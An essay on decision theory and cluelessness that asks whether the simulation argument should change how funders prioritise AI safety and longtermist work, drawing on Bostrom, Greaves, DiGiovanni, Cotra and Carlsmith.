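Bostrom argued in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that the implications of being simulated are "not all that radical", because our best guide to how the simulators set up our world is the ordinary empirical study of it. He concluded that learning we are simulated should change most of our beliefs only slightly, and should not make us "go crazy" or stop making plans and predictions for tomorrow.

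This is good advice for most purposes. An engineer in a simulation still has to account for the strength of steel, or the bridge will fall down. If a training method makes AI systems more honest in every experiment, a researcher has the same reason to use it whether or not the experiments took place in a simulation.

But we can't infer from observed regularities how long the simulation will last. Suppose one simulator plans to stop our world in 2040 and another plans to let it run for a million years. Everything we have seen would look the same in both cases, so our observations don't favour either. We might give the early stop a lower probability because it seems a more arbitrary plan, but that is a judgement about simulators, not an observed regularity. Bostrom's advice therefore supports plans with near-term benefits much better than plans whose benefits come in the distant future.

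Bostrom's advice to carry on was for people who know as little about simulators as we do now, and he allowed for exceptions in the same paper. If simulators tend to save computing power by ending simulations before the people in them reach technological maturity, our best hope is that mature civilisations almost never run ancestor simulations. He also expected the simulation hypothesis to have many more empirical implications once we learn more about what advanced civilisations want and what resources they have.

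The other exception is that simulators might reward or punish us, perhaps by moral standards. No civilisation could be sure that it was unsimulated, so the simulators would have the same reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's reason. Bostrom suggested that this might create a universal ethical imperative that came "from nowhere".

However, this circle works only if people already think that simulators are more likely to reward kindness than cruelty. If everyone expected simulators to reward good entertainment, the same logic would give people at every level an extra reason to be entertaining. Even if simulators judge us morally, AI developers and funders who already believe they are doing the right thing get no new advice.

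### When unknown effects do cancel

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total effects are better or worse than those of an alternative. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some kinds of ignorance about consequences are harmless but others may not be.

Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and also delays others whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a different child as a result, and that child's actions will affect millions of lives. These side effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

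An action's side effects probably won't actually cancel out. Suppose it has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and with a million side effects it will be about 800. We therefore have almost no idea whether an act such as helping an old lady will turn out for the best.

The side effects of helping someone cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help does. Greaves thinks we should give both stories the same credence, so they don't affect which action has the higher expected value. This is simple cluelessness, and she thinks it doesn't stop us from choosing well.

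The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we can think of three motives that would lead simulators to end a world that slows down AI, and one that would lead them to reward it. The chance that they would end it is 50% if we treat the two responses as equally likely, but 75% if we treat the four motives as equally likely.

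Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle is safe to use. She thinks it is clearly safe when two stories match in every relevant detail, as they do in the old lady example.

Some stories about simulators cancel out. If you worry that simulators will punish you for putting on your left shoe first, you should worry just as much that they will punish you for putting on the right one first. Because such worries offset each other, a funder can ignore simulators with arbitrary tastes.

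### When there are reasons on both sides

Simulators might reward a civilisation for slowing AI development because they admire careful handling of danger. They might also end the simulation because they built it to study superintelligence and don't want to wait. We can't assume these possibilities cancel out by symmetry, because the first depends on what advanced civilisations value and the second on why they run simulations.

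Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, and different reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. The doomsday argument's conflicting implications for what to do about extinction have a similar structure.

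Her main example is bednets. Saving a child's life increases the population by the child and any descendants, although lower child mortality may also reduce birth rates. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. We can't assume that these arguments balance just because the question is unsettled.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even in simple cases it may not be safe to assume that effects cancel.

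To see how much depends on an exact balance, suppose slowing AI is worth 1,000 units for ordinary reasons. If we are in a simulation whose creators approve of slowing AI, they will reward us with a million units. If they disapprove, they will end the simulation, and we will lose a million units. In all other cases, only the ordinary reasons matter.

| Credence in simulators who would reward slowing AI | Credence in simulators who would end the run | Expected effect through simulators | Total value of slowing AI |
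|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 31% | 29% | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| 29% | 31% | −20,000 | −19,000 |
| 25% to 35% | 25% to 35% | −100,000 to 100,000 | −99,000 to 101,000 |

When both credences are 30%, the two kinds of simulators cancel out and the decision depends on the ordinary reasons. Moving each credence one percentage point in opposite directions makes the simulators 20 times as important as the ordinary reasons. Slowing AI is still the better choice only if the credence in simulators who would end the run is less than 0.1 percentage points higher than the other credence, and nobody can estimate the aims of unknown beings that precisely.

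For the effects to cancel, the stakes have to match as well as the credences. If both credences are 30% but the loss from ending the run is 1.1 million units and the possible gain is 1 million, the expected effect is −30,000 units.

A funder could reply that both credences should be far lower. If the credence in simulators who would end the run is below 0.1%, that possibility can't reverse the ordinary verdict, even if no simulators would reward us. This defence is reasonable, but a funder who makes it is claiming to know that simulators who would end the run are very unlikely, and so can no longer object that simulators' aims are unknowable. The defence also needs an even lower credence if the stakes are higher.

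### When credences are only a range

Someone may feel unable to choose between probabilities of 29% and 31%, or even between 25% and 35%. Philosophers say such a person has imprecise credences, which we can represent with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Greaves explores this as a way to understand complex cluelessness.

In the last row of the table, slowing AI is better on some of the functions in the set and worse on others. Doubling the ordinary value of slowing AI to 2,000 units would not settle which option is better, because the range would move only to between −98,000 and 102,000. By contrast, if two options were exactly equal, adding one unit to either would make it the better option.

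Our ordinary reasons are therefore enough to decide what to do if the simulators' effects cancel, but not if we are left with a range of credences that we can't narrow.

What we may do in that case depends on how we extend the rule of maximising expected value. Greaves compares three versions:

- Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another option is better on every probability function in the set. We may then either slow AI or not.
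- Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any of the functions. Both choices are then wrong.
- Under a supervaluational rule, there may be no fact about whether an option is permissible when the functions disagree. That is the result for both choices here.

Greaves tentatively finds the supervaluational rule the most promising, if cluelessness is a deep problem. She thinks the liberal rule makes the choice too much like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people in that situation would pick one, but many are much more uncomfortable choosing between charities with unknown long-term effects.

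Under the liberal rule, the simulation argument would not require a funder who wants to slow AI to change course, but the rule would equally allow them to switch to speeding AI up. The funder could therefore no longer claim that their current grants do more good than the alternative.

Greaves also takes seriously the more orthodox view that a rational person adopts precise credences and acts on them. That would give the funder a definite answer, but on the table's figures, considerations about simulators would determine that answer unless the credences were almost exactly equal. Neither view gives the funder a general reason to ignore simulators.

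### Where the symmetry breaks

We may have evidence about simulations even if we know nothing about the people who run them. For example, Tomasik points out that short simulations take less computing power than long ones. There is no equally plausible story in which stopping early takes more computing power.

Suppose a simulator splits its computing power equally between runs of 100 years and runs of 10,000 years, and each run includes one period like ours. If every simulated year takes the same amount of computing power, it can complete 100 short runs for each long one. About 99% of its simulated people at our stage would then be in short runs. Even if it used 99% of its computing power on long runs, about half of the people at our stage would be in short runs.

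Motives still matter somewhat, because simulators who want to know how a civilisation fares over 10,000 years have no use for shorter runs. But the calculation requires only that some simulators are satisfied with short runs, whatever their purpose. If we are simulated, this gives us a reason to favour actions that bring benefits soon, though people who prioritise the case where we are unsimulated may still prefer to work on the far future.

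We can infer less about whether to slow AI from the computing power a simulation needs. Slower progress gives everyone more time if simulators stop a run when superintelligence starts to use too much computing power, but it makes no difference if they stop it on a fixed date. They might also stop a world that makes too little progress because it bores them, but this is a guess about their motives. The demand for computing power is therefore a slight reason to slow down, although a strong enough guess about motives could outweigh it.

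Our world's continued existence is also evidence. If simulators always ended a run as soon as its people started discussing simulations, ours would have ended long ago. We can rule out simulators who immediately end a run over things people have already done. This gives us a small reason to prefer familiar actions to new ones. It doesn't help us decide whether to build superintelligence, because both superintelligence and a permanent worldwide ban on it would be new.

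The claim that we have no evidence is too strong. If simulators exist, we know something about the resources they would need and what they have tolerated, though almost nothing about what they would find admirable or boring.

### Whether the objection proves too much

A funder who dismisses simulators because their responses are unknowable may have to dismiss much of longtermism, since the effects of AI safety work on people a million years from now are also hard to know. Research on controlling AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make companies complacent or help them build dangerous systems sooner. The funder can't avoid the problem by funding bednets instead, since we don't know their total effects either.

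Greaves points out that the same difficulty arises in ordinary decisions, such as whether a government should go to war or whether someone should have children or give up caffeine. There are good reasons on both sides and no standard way to weigh them, yet most people manage to choose. She thinks being paralysed by every such decision would be closer to a pathology than to good reasoning. So either donors who feel paralysed are also worrying too much, or something else explains why their decisions feel different.

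The funder therefore needs to say why simulators deserve less attention than other uncertain effects. A plausible answer is that we can learn about some effects from experience but not others. A person can give up caffeine for a month and see how they feel. AI researchers can test whether a method works on today's systems, but they can't observe its effects on the distant future. Nobody can observe how simulators respond to AI policy, at least until it is too late to change the policy.

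This answer is reasonable, but it also counts against the usual longtermist case. A funder who ignores simulators because there is no feedback should also put less weight on the vast numbers of lives in the distant future. They could still support AI safety for the sake of people alive now, if the danger is large and near enough.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Someone could accept that the objection applies to longtermism in general, rather than treat this as a reason to reject it. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times gives us no reason to choose one strategy over another. Simulators are only a small part of the problem, because we also have to account for possibilities we have never thought of, which he groups as the "catch-all".

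Even the possibilities we have thought of are vague. "A misaligned AI takes over" could mean that it turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves 1% of what it controls to humans. DiGiovanni therefore considers many ways to fill in the details and assign probabilities to them. He counts one strategy as better than another only if it has a higher expected value whichever of these ways is used.

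DiGiovanni objects to assuming that the unknown possibilities favour neither side, because what we have discovered so far should affect what we expect from the rest. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, then realise that a hostile AI could exploit people's sympathy to gain power. You should perhaps expect to find more problems of this kind, but it is unclear how many.

The considerations we think of are also a biased sample. People who are eager to act may think mainly of reasons why their plans will work, and everyone is influenced by their own interests and the people they talk to. This is a serious problem for claims about simulators, because people who think about AI all day are likely to imagine simulators who care about AI, such as the paperclip maximiser in *Our Reality*. If they think of as many simulators who would reward a policy as would punish it, that balance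 may reflect their own habits of thought more than what simulators are like.

DiGiovanni applies his method to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that working on it could lower the probability that a rogue AI permanently determines the future by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1. It could also lower the probability that relatively benevolent humans do so by up to 0.5 points, or raise it by up to 1. Even if only a future shaped by benevolent humans had any value, we couldn't say whether the work was good or bad.

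He admits he made up these numbers and says his point is that we have no basis for narrower ranges. But his conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are. If we had good evidence that control work always made a benevolent future more likely, and that its other effects were small, control work would again be better than doing nothing. Experiments on AI systems could provide some of this evidence, though they could not show how the work would affect politics or the distant future.

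DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who think that no reasonable set of credences includes one on which $100 spent on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation, a twenty-fifth of their estimate for bednets. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate the ways such work could backfire.

If DiGiovanni is right, nothing we do is better or worse, but that doesn't justify acting as though he is wrong if our doubt is only about how vague our estimates should be. Suppose you give 50% credence to the last row of the table and 50% to the ordinary value of 1,000 units. Slowing AI is then worth between −49,000 and 51,000 units, so you still can't say whether it is good or bad. Acting as though he is wrong is more plausible if you doubt his whole account of rational choice, because you could then follow the account that gives you an answer. Even then, you would have to decide how to compare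 the two accounts.

For *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when we understand a decision well enough to trust our best guess and when we should suspend judgement. The essay argues that we can clearly trust our best guess in at least some decisions, such as whether to press a button that is guaranteed to have catastrophic consequences overall. We should probably suspend judgement about simulators.

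*The Learning Trap* considers whether people make better decisions when they use precise credences. DiGiovanni objects that we can't measure "better" without knowing which outcomes are better, and that precise estimates have proved useful mainly where people get feedback. The essay responds by simulating the decision-makers on a computer, where the programmer knows the true value of each outcome. This deals with the measurement problem, but it is harder to show that success in such a model would carry over to decisions whose results nobody will observe.

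*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that we can sometimes have good reasons to prefer an action for its consequences even if some reasonable credences don't give it a higher expected value. It also recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments than to elaborate ones.

A rule like this would let a funder reject many of the proposals about simulators, since they rely on several guesses about motives. It would be harder to reject the point that a long simulation needs more computing power than a short one, because that takes only one step of reasoning. The funder could therefore ignore what simulators might think of AI policy but would still have some reason to give more weight to the next few decades.

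## What funders and researchers have done, and the reasons they give

If the arguments give funders even a weak reason to favour the next few decades, some funders may have acted on it, but we can't tell from their grants alone. When a research agenda or a laboratory's safety framework never mentions simulations, we can't tell why from the document. Its writers may think the argument is false, or they may think it matters but worry about looking foolish.

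People who studied the arguments and then described what they did next, such as Ajeya Cotra, Joseph Carlsmith and Rob Wiblin, are better evidence. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin worked. AI companies and governments may have quite different reasons.

### Traces in longtermist research

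The research group Convergence Analysis set out to list the crucial questions for longtermists. In unpolished notes for that project, Michael Aird gathered further topics that might belong on the list. His entries on simulations and anthropics both open with the question "Does this affect anyone's decisions?" He didn't answer it, but he collected passages that help to.

Anthropic reasoning has played a small role in estimates of risk. In a review of methods for estimating existential risk, quoted by Aird, Beard and colleagues report that Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the anthropic shadow when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments. The review also cites Manheim, who concluded that such effects leave us quite uncertain how well past pandemics indicate present risk. But Beard and colleagues say that most work ignores the shadow. If Thomas is right that survivors should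 believe the frequencies they see, ignoring it does no harm.

Aird quotes a disagreement about simulations between two people who have influenced longtermist priorities. One of them, MacAskill, wrote that the case for AI safety is much weaker if we live in a simulation. Some of his reasons resembled Stafforini's argument about extinction. He also suspected that we were missing a crucial consideration about how to act.

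Carl Shulman replied with an example. Suppose people at a pivotal time can influence 10⁶⁰ future people, and simulators replay their lives 10⁵⁰ times, but the simulated people can affect only their own lives. The unsimulated people then have nearly all the influence, so a strategy for everyone in this position should aim at the unsimulated case. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if most of the value in history lay in simulations.

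His figures are closer to that exception than they look. If each simulation contains all 8 billion people now alive, 10⁵⁰ simulations contain 8 × 10⁵⁹ lives, almost as many as the 10⁶⁰ future people. Simulated people can presumably also help one another, so the choice would depend on how much good people can do for each group. MacAskill and Shulman both treated the argument as relevant, but they disagreed about whether it should change anyone's priorities.

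### Splitting a budget among outlooks

Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give away, and part of Ajeya Cotra's job as a senior research analyst there was to help decide how to divide it. She described the problem in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Worldview diversification means splitting a budget among several outlooks on how to do good, instead of giving everything to the one that seems best.

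The foundation had three main outlooks. One was longtermist and focused on reducing existential risk. The other two were near-termist, one focused on helping people and the other giving great weight to animals. Cotra stressed that the near-termists also cared about future people. For example, they funded Target Malaria, a project to eradicate malaria, partly because it would help people not yet born. But they distrusted any chain of philosophical reasoning that ended with reducing existential risk as the only goal.

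One way to divide the money is by credence, so someone who gives longtermism a credence of 10% would give it 10% of the budget. Another is to multiply each outlook's credence by the amount of good at stake under that outlook. Longtermism then gets the whole budget, because its supporters think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Cotra didn't think diminishing returns would prevent this, because a longtermist who ran out of good projects would save the next dollar for a later opportunity rather than spend it on people alive today.

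The simulation and doomsday arguments mainly change how much is at stake, so how much they can matter depends on which of these methods a funder uses. If a funder splits its money by credence, cutting the expected future from 10²⁴ lives to 10¹⁴ does not change the longtermist share. The arguments can change that share only by making the funder less confident in longtermism.

Cotra's third method, fairness agreements, is more sensitive to them. Three imaginary people, one for each outlook, each receive a third of the money before they know anything about the world. The longtermist would agree to give up money if existential risk turned out to be tiny, in return for extra money if it turned out to be high. Cotra's example of a tiny risk was a world where the worst danger was a one-in-10-million chance of a deadly asteroid. The longtermist might also agree to give up money if the future turned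 out to be unexpectedly small.

What counts as unexpected is hard to say. If the three people made their agreement at the beginning of the universe, the longtermist would give up influence in almost every possible world to get more in the very largest ones. Our universe has a great many stars but could have had far more, so the longtermist might have almost no claim on the money here. Cotra suggested dividing perhaps a quarter of the budget by fairness agreements, and only part of that quarter by this extreme version.

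In practice, longtermism did well in funding decisions. Carlsmith quotes a 2018 post in which Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, expected longtermism to receive at least half of all available capital. Cotra guessed that the colleagues who disagreed most about longtermism's share would still differ by not much more than a factor of two.

By the time of the interview, the foundation was moving towards 10 or 20 smaller categories of grant. Staff estimated the cost-effectiveness of each category and considered how strange its goal seemed, how much feedback it offered, how easily they might be fooling themselves and how much it resembled a Pascal's mugging. Faster vaccine manufacturing did well on these tests. Paying people with no track record to take a machine learning degree, in the hope that they would work on AI safety, did worse. Staff would still fund projects that did badly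 if the estimated benefits were large enough. A grant to influence simulators would probably fail all these tests, and nobody could estimate its benefits.

### Cotra's train to crazy town

Before that interview, Cotra had investigated how large the long-term future could be, starting with whether people could settle other stars. She found the case easiest to defend if computers running human minds made the journey, because a ship carrying a living colony would have to be huge. Wiblin pointed out that even a 50% chance of failure would only halve the expected size of the future. The doomsday and simulation arguments could reduce it much more.

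Cotra leaned towards SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument, but she admitted this was partly because she wanted to reach a normal conclusion. She was also uneasy about where SIA leads. It seemed to imply that the universe was packed with copies of Wiblin having the same conversation with her, because that would make his experience as common as possible.

Cotra found it hard to escape the simulation argument by calling it unlikely. If the future could contain 10⁴⁰ people, someone who puts the chance of many simulations at one in 10 million reduces the importance of the future, relative to the present, from 10⁴⁰ to about 10 million. To keep the original figure, they would need to put the chance at around one in 10⁴⁰, and she doubted that anyone could be so sure. Like Tomasik's calculation, this one assumes that people count the good done by all their simulated copies, or accept SIA.

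The argument didn't give her a clear reason to switch to near-term projects either. If we are simulated, she said, most of the effects of anything we do, including buying bednets, may depend on how much computing power it uses and what the simulators would otherwise have done with that power.

She gave up the project without publishing it because she didn't want to do all the work needed to reach firm conclusions. But it had changed her attitude. She told 80,000 Hours that she had been at her "peak astronomical waste fanaticism" before she started, and that afterwards she felt she had found her limits.

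Cotra compared this kind of reasoning to a "train to crazy town". Her near-termist colleagues got off before the conclusion that only existential risk matters. Longtermists accepted that conclusion, but she now saw that the train went further, to simulations and the ethics of infinite worlds. She decided to stop at longtermism and expected to spend most of her energy on existential risk. But she had more sympathy for colleagues who got off earlier, because she now felt the same discomfort about going further.

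This is the clearest case of these arguments affecting someone who helped to direct a large budget. They made her less willing to stake everything on the style of reasoning that had led her to longtermism, and so more comfortable with splitting the money, though they didn't convince her that humanity's future is small or that we are simulated. Her account does not show how much money, if any, moved as a result. In 2024 she was still working on AI safety, leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical research in the field, according to a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

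Discomfort with a conclusion is an uncertain guide to when to stop following an argument, because it can be a sign of a hidden mistake or merely of unfamiliarity. Carlsmith points out that effective altruists already accept claims that many people find strange, such as that a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a certainty of saving one. He also thinks that the series of increasingly strange arguments has no clear beginning or end, since common sense contains philosophical assumptions too. Nobody has to choose a single stopping point, because a person can think an argument is worth researching without betting much money on it.

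### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom had considered what to do about this kind of uncertainty in his 2014 talk. He had no precise answer, but he suggested six partial remedies:

- Avoid hasty actions, especially irrevocable ones.
- Pay for more analysis to find the missing considerations.
- Change one's estimates less than a new argument seems to require.
- Give several moral theories a say in the decision.
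- Put more weight on near-term and convenient goals.
- Build up civilisation's ability to think wisely about such questions.

The third remedy follows from the history of reversals. Suppose a policy looks worth 10 units until a new argument implies that it is worth −10. If you think there is a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the original value, the policy's expected value is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2. Dropping the policy still makes sense if the change itself loses nothing, but not if it loses more than two units. A funder who has spent years building up a research field might therefore reasonably keep supporting it.

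The fourth remedy is a parliament Bostrom imagined, in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. Their bargain would look much like worldview diversification. But the parliament deals with uncertainty about values, and whether we are simulated is a question of fact. If every delegate cares only about total welfare, a parliament won't help them decide what to do given a 20% chance that we are simulated.

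The fifth remedy is for people with mixed motives. In Bostrom's example, someone partly selfish and partly altruistic might give more weight to their selfish goals if the conclusions of their altruistic reasoning keep changing, until those conclusions stabilize. A foundation could likewise give more weight to its near-termist grants. But this would let anyone escape a demanding conclusion by finding enough puzzles in it.

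Bostrom also proposed looking for signposts, which are intermediate goals that can stand in for the final one. A good signpost has to be "visible from afar", so that we can tell whether an action brings us closer to it, and we need strong reasons to think that getting closer is good. "Maximise expected value" fails the first test because it doesn't help anyone choose between two actions. "Maximise the number of people in this room" passes it, but we have no strong reason to think that having more people in the room is good.

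We can't tell which actions would please our simulators, and we may have no good reason to want to please them. Bostrom's tentative suggestions included more international cooperation, but he thought that even everyday improvements could be hard to judge. For example, setting up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department makes it slightly more efficient, but if this speeds up AI, it may make the world worse in expectation.

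### Carlsmith's policy of exploring and waiting

Carlsmith takes a similar position in the conclusion of his thesis. He wants philosophers to put serious effort into following strange arguments as far as they go, but he would be slower to base high-stakes decisions on them, especially if they conflict with common-sense values or still seem more clever than convincing.

Carlsmith is cautious partly because an argument much like the simulation argument leads to a conclusion he firmly rejects. According to some cosmological theories, particles moving at random will very occasionally form a brain with memories like ours, which falls apart almost at once. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. In a large enough universe, they could outnumber ordinary people, and under a rule of indifference each of us should then conclude that we are probably one. Carlsmith is sure he isn't, though he can't say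 exactly where the reasoning fails, and he takes the resemblance between the two arguments as a warning sign. Unlike a Boltzmann brain, though, a simulated person need not expect to disintegrate immediately.

Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023), in *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, asked Carlsmith what the simulation argument means in practice. He said he had thought much less about this than about the argument itself, but as a first approximation he would act as though he were not in a simulation, as the Napoleon reply recommends. He also thought some people were too eager to hear that the argument makes no difference, and that they lose interest once they learn it doesn't change which groceries they should buy.

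Carlsmith also offered a test for proposals based on strange arguments. The argument should recommend something that seems "actively better than having the future people deal with it", not just be one that could matter.

The earlier proposals differ in whether they can wait. Greene's ban on ancestor simulations can wait until someone is close to being able to run them, and so can most of the spending on Saad's salvation simulations. The near-term help Tomasik argues for can't wait, because many of the people it would help will be dead by the time our successors have settled the question. A decision about whether superintelligence might trigger a shutdown has to come before anyone builds it.

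For most other questions, Carlsmith favours what he calls wisdom longtermism, which aims at a civilisation wise and capable enough to understand questions like these and act on the answers. Welfare longtermism aims instead at the wellbeing of future people, but a wise civilisation might conclude that something else matters most. Both views support many current priorities, such as avoiding extinction and an AI takeover. They could disagree about a future full of happy people who never examined their values, which would do well on welfare but badly on wisdom.

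AI may also make it less useful to work on these puzzles now. Carlsmith recalled an image from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of someone wondering whether to keep digging a hole when a bulldozer is on its way. If AI soon speeds up research, years of human work on anthropics may bring the answer forward only slightly. It could be better to work instead on making sure that the arrival of AI goes well.

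Carlsmith still wanted a few people to check whether any of these questions is too urgent to leave to successors. Cotra went further and called the implications of simulation perhaps the most neglected question about global priorities relative to its importance. She counted about two people working on it, which she called basically zero, and said she would be interested in funding more. The Future of Humanity Institute had already funded Carlsmith's doctoral research on such questions with a scholarship, and he thanked Karnofsky for flexibility and support while he finished it.

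Researchers who have heard of the arguments but never studied them may be right to leave them alone. In the interview, Carlsmith discussed "epistemic learned helplessness", a term from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had read conspiracy theories and their rebuttals in turn and found each convincing, so he stopped treating his sense of being convinced as good evidence. Carlsmith himself had treated the simulation argument as merely interesting until he studied it in detail. Leaving the argument to others is a sensible division of labour, but it works only if somebody studies it and others hear what they find.

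### Whether wiser successors will exist

Carlsmith's policy of leaving the question to wiser descendants assumes that there will be some. He raises this objection himself. If we live in a simulation, or if most civilisations at our stage die before they mature, we may have no such descendants, whatever we do.

The problem is much worse for some of his topics than for others. The ethics of infinite worlds gives no reason to think humanity will end soon, so our descendants have as good a chance of working on it as on anything else. But the simulation argument suggests that our world may stop early, and the doomsday argument and SIA's case for a late great filter both imply that we will have few successors. If these arguments are correct, they are therefore the hardest to leave to successors.

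Suppose there is an 80% chance that we are unsimulated, and that our chance of having wiser successors is 50% if we are unsimulated and 1% if we are simulated. The 1% is what matters when deciding whether to wait for successors to work out what simulated people should do. The overall chance of having them is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 40%, which may make waiting look reasonable, but almost all of that comes from the unsimulated case. Successors in an unsimulated world might work out the answer, but it would come too late to help anyone in a simulation that had already ended.

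Waiting may be acceptable if little is at stake in a simulation. Someone who accepts the Napoleon reply plans for the unsimulated case anyway, where successors are more likely. Someone who thinks near-term help repeats across a vast number of simulated worlds can't dismiss the simulated case so easily. Waiting is therefore not neutral between these two views.

Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that ignoring an issue is like not voting, because other forces then decide it. Ignoring an issue is often the right choice, since nobody has time to consider everything. But a funder who leaves the simulation argument to successors is still acting on some view of it in the meantime.

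Carlsmith warns against assuming that if humanity avoids extinction, its successors will automatically think carefully and act on what they learn. Wisdom longtermism therefore requires more than a plan to survive, because it also has to prevent a dictator or a badly designed AI from blocking that inquiry.

People might have to make some decisions about AI before anyone has the wisdom to make them. Cotra wondered whether simulated people should still try to align AI with their own goals, or should use it to find out what the outside world wants and then decide whether to cooperate. If most of what matters lies outside the simulation, an AI that is misaligned with us might be less bad than it seems. She did not know the answers. Developers can avoid committing to an answer by building systems that people can still correct. That requires knowing how to keep such systems under control, which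 is an ordinary goal of AI safety.

The wait for AI to settle these questions might be fairly short. In the later interview, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task they could do remotely from a computer. Such systems could presumably work on anthropics too. But that is also roughly when an AI takeover would become possible, and when simulators interested in the arrival of superintelligence might end their simulations. A policy of waiting may therefore fail just before AI can answer the questions.

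### Why the arguments have had so little effect

The best-supported explanation is that people can't see what to do with the arguments. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours' listeners that he stopped thinking about them because he couldn't see how more analysis would change his behaviour, not because they were too weird. The case for caring about the long-term future led to actions he could understand, while the simulation argument felt "slippery". Cotra said her view was very similar.

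Cotra's next large project was a report on when transformative AI might arrive. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was deciding where to expand its giving, and she thought this was the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget. She could estimate how much computing power such a system might need and when someone could afford it, whereas she had no comparable way to study simulators. The finished report gave a median date between 2050 and 2060.

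This explains why Wiblin and Cotra stopped, but it is weaker evidence that there is nothing useful to find. If only about two people were looking, they could easily have missed something.

There is also first-hand evidence for discomfort as an explanation. Cotra said the reasoning had taken her somewhere weirder than she was comfortable with, though Wiblin denied that discomfort was his reason. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people are probably less willing to spend years looking for practical implications of an idea that makes them uneasy.

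Another explanation is that the arguments favour what people were doing anyway. Carlsmith, for example, thought about simulations and concluded that he should mostly carry on as before. He also notes that many longtermists already choose projects that look good on near-term grounds, such as preventing engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. Near-term and far-future reasons overlap for much AI safety work too. But this shows only that funders could consider the arguments and still justify their choices. There is little evidence that anyone weighed the arguments before deciding, apart from people like Carlsmith who describe their own reasoning.

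Concern for reputation may also be a reason, though this is partly conjecture. In explaining why Open Philanthropy didn't put all its money into longtermism, Cotra said it didn't want to "look like a failure" by funding only one kind of philanthropy whose results might not appear for decades. A foundation with this worry would probably be even more reluctant to justify a grant by appealing to simulators, but she didn't say so. Carlsmith's thesis gives some indirect support. He says longtermists sometimes keep their recommendations moderate for strategic reasons, though he thinks they often do so because they want conclusions that survive several kinds of scrutiny.

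Urgency is the most speculative of these explanations. People who expect transformative AI within a decade have an obvious reason to work on laboratory safety before anthropics, and Carlsmith's use of the bulldozer image supports that choice. But neither Cotra nor Wiblin gave lack of time as the main reason for dropping the subject. In 2021, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 30 to 40 years away, so short timelines can't explain why she had stopped by then, though they may explain why fewer people would start now.

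A funder could find out which explanation applies to its own decisions by writing down, in advance, the probability of our being in a simulation at which it would change its grants. If it thinks the true probability is lower, it has considered the argument and has a reason to carry on. If no probability would change its grants, it should be able to explain why the same projects would still be best in a simulation.
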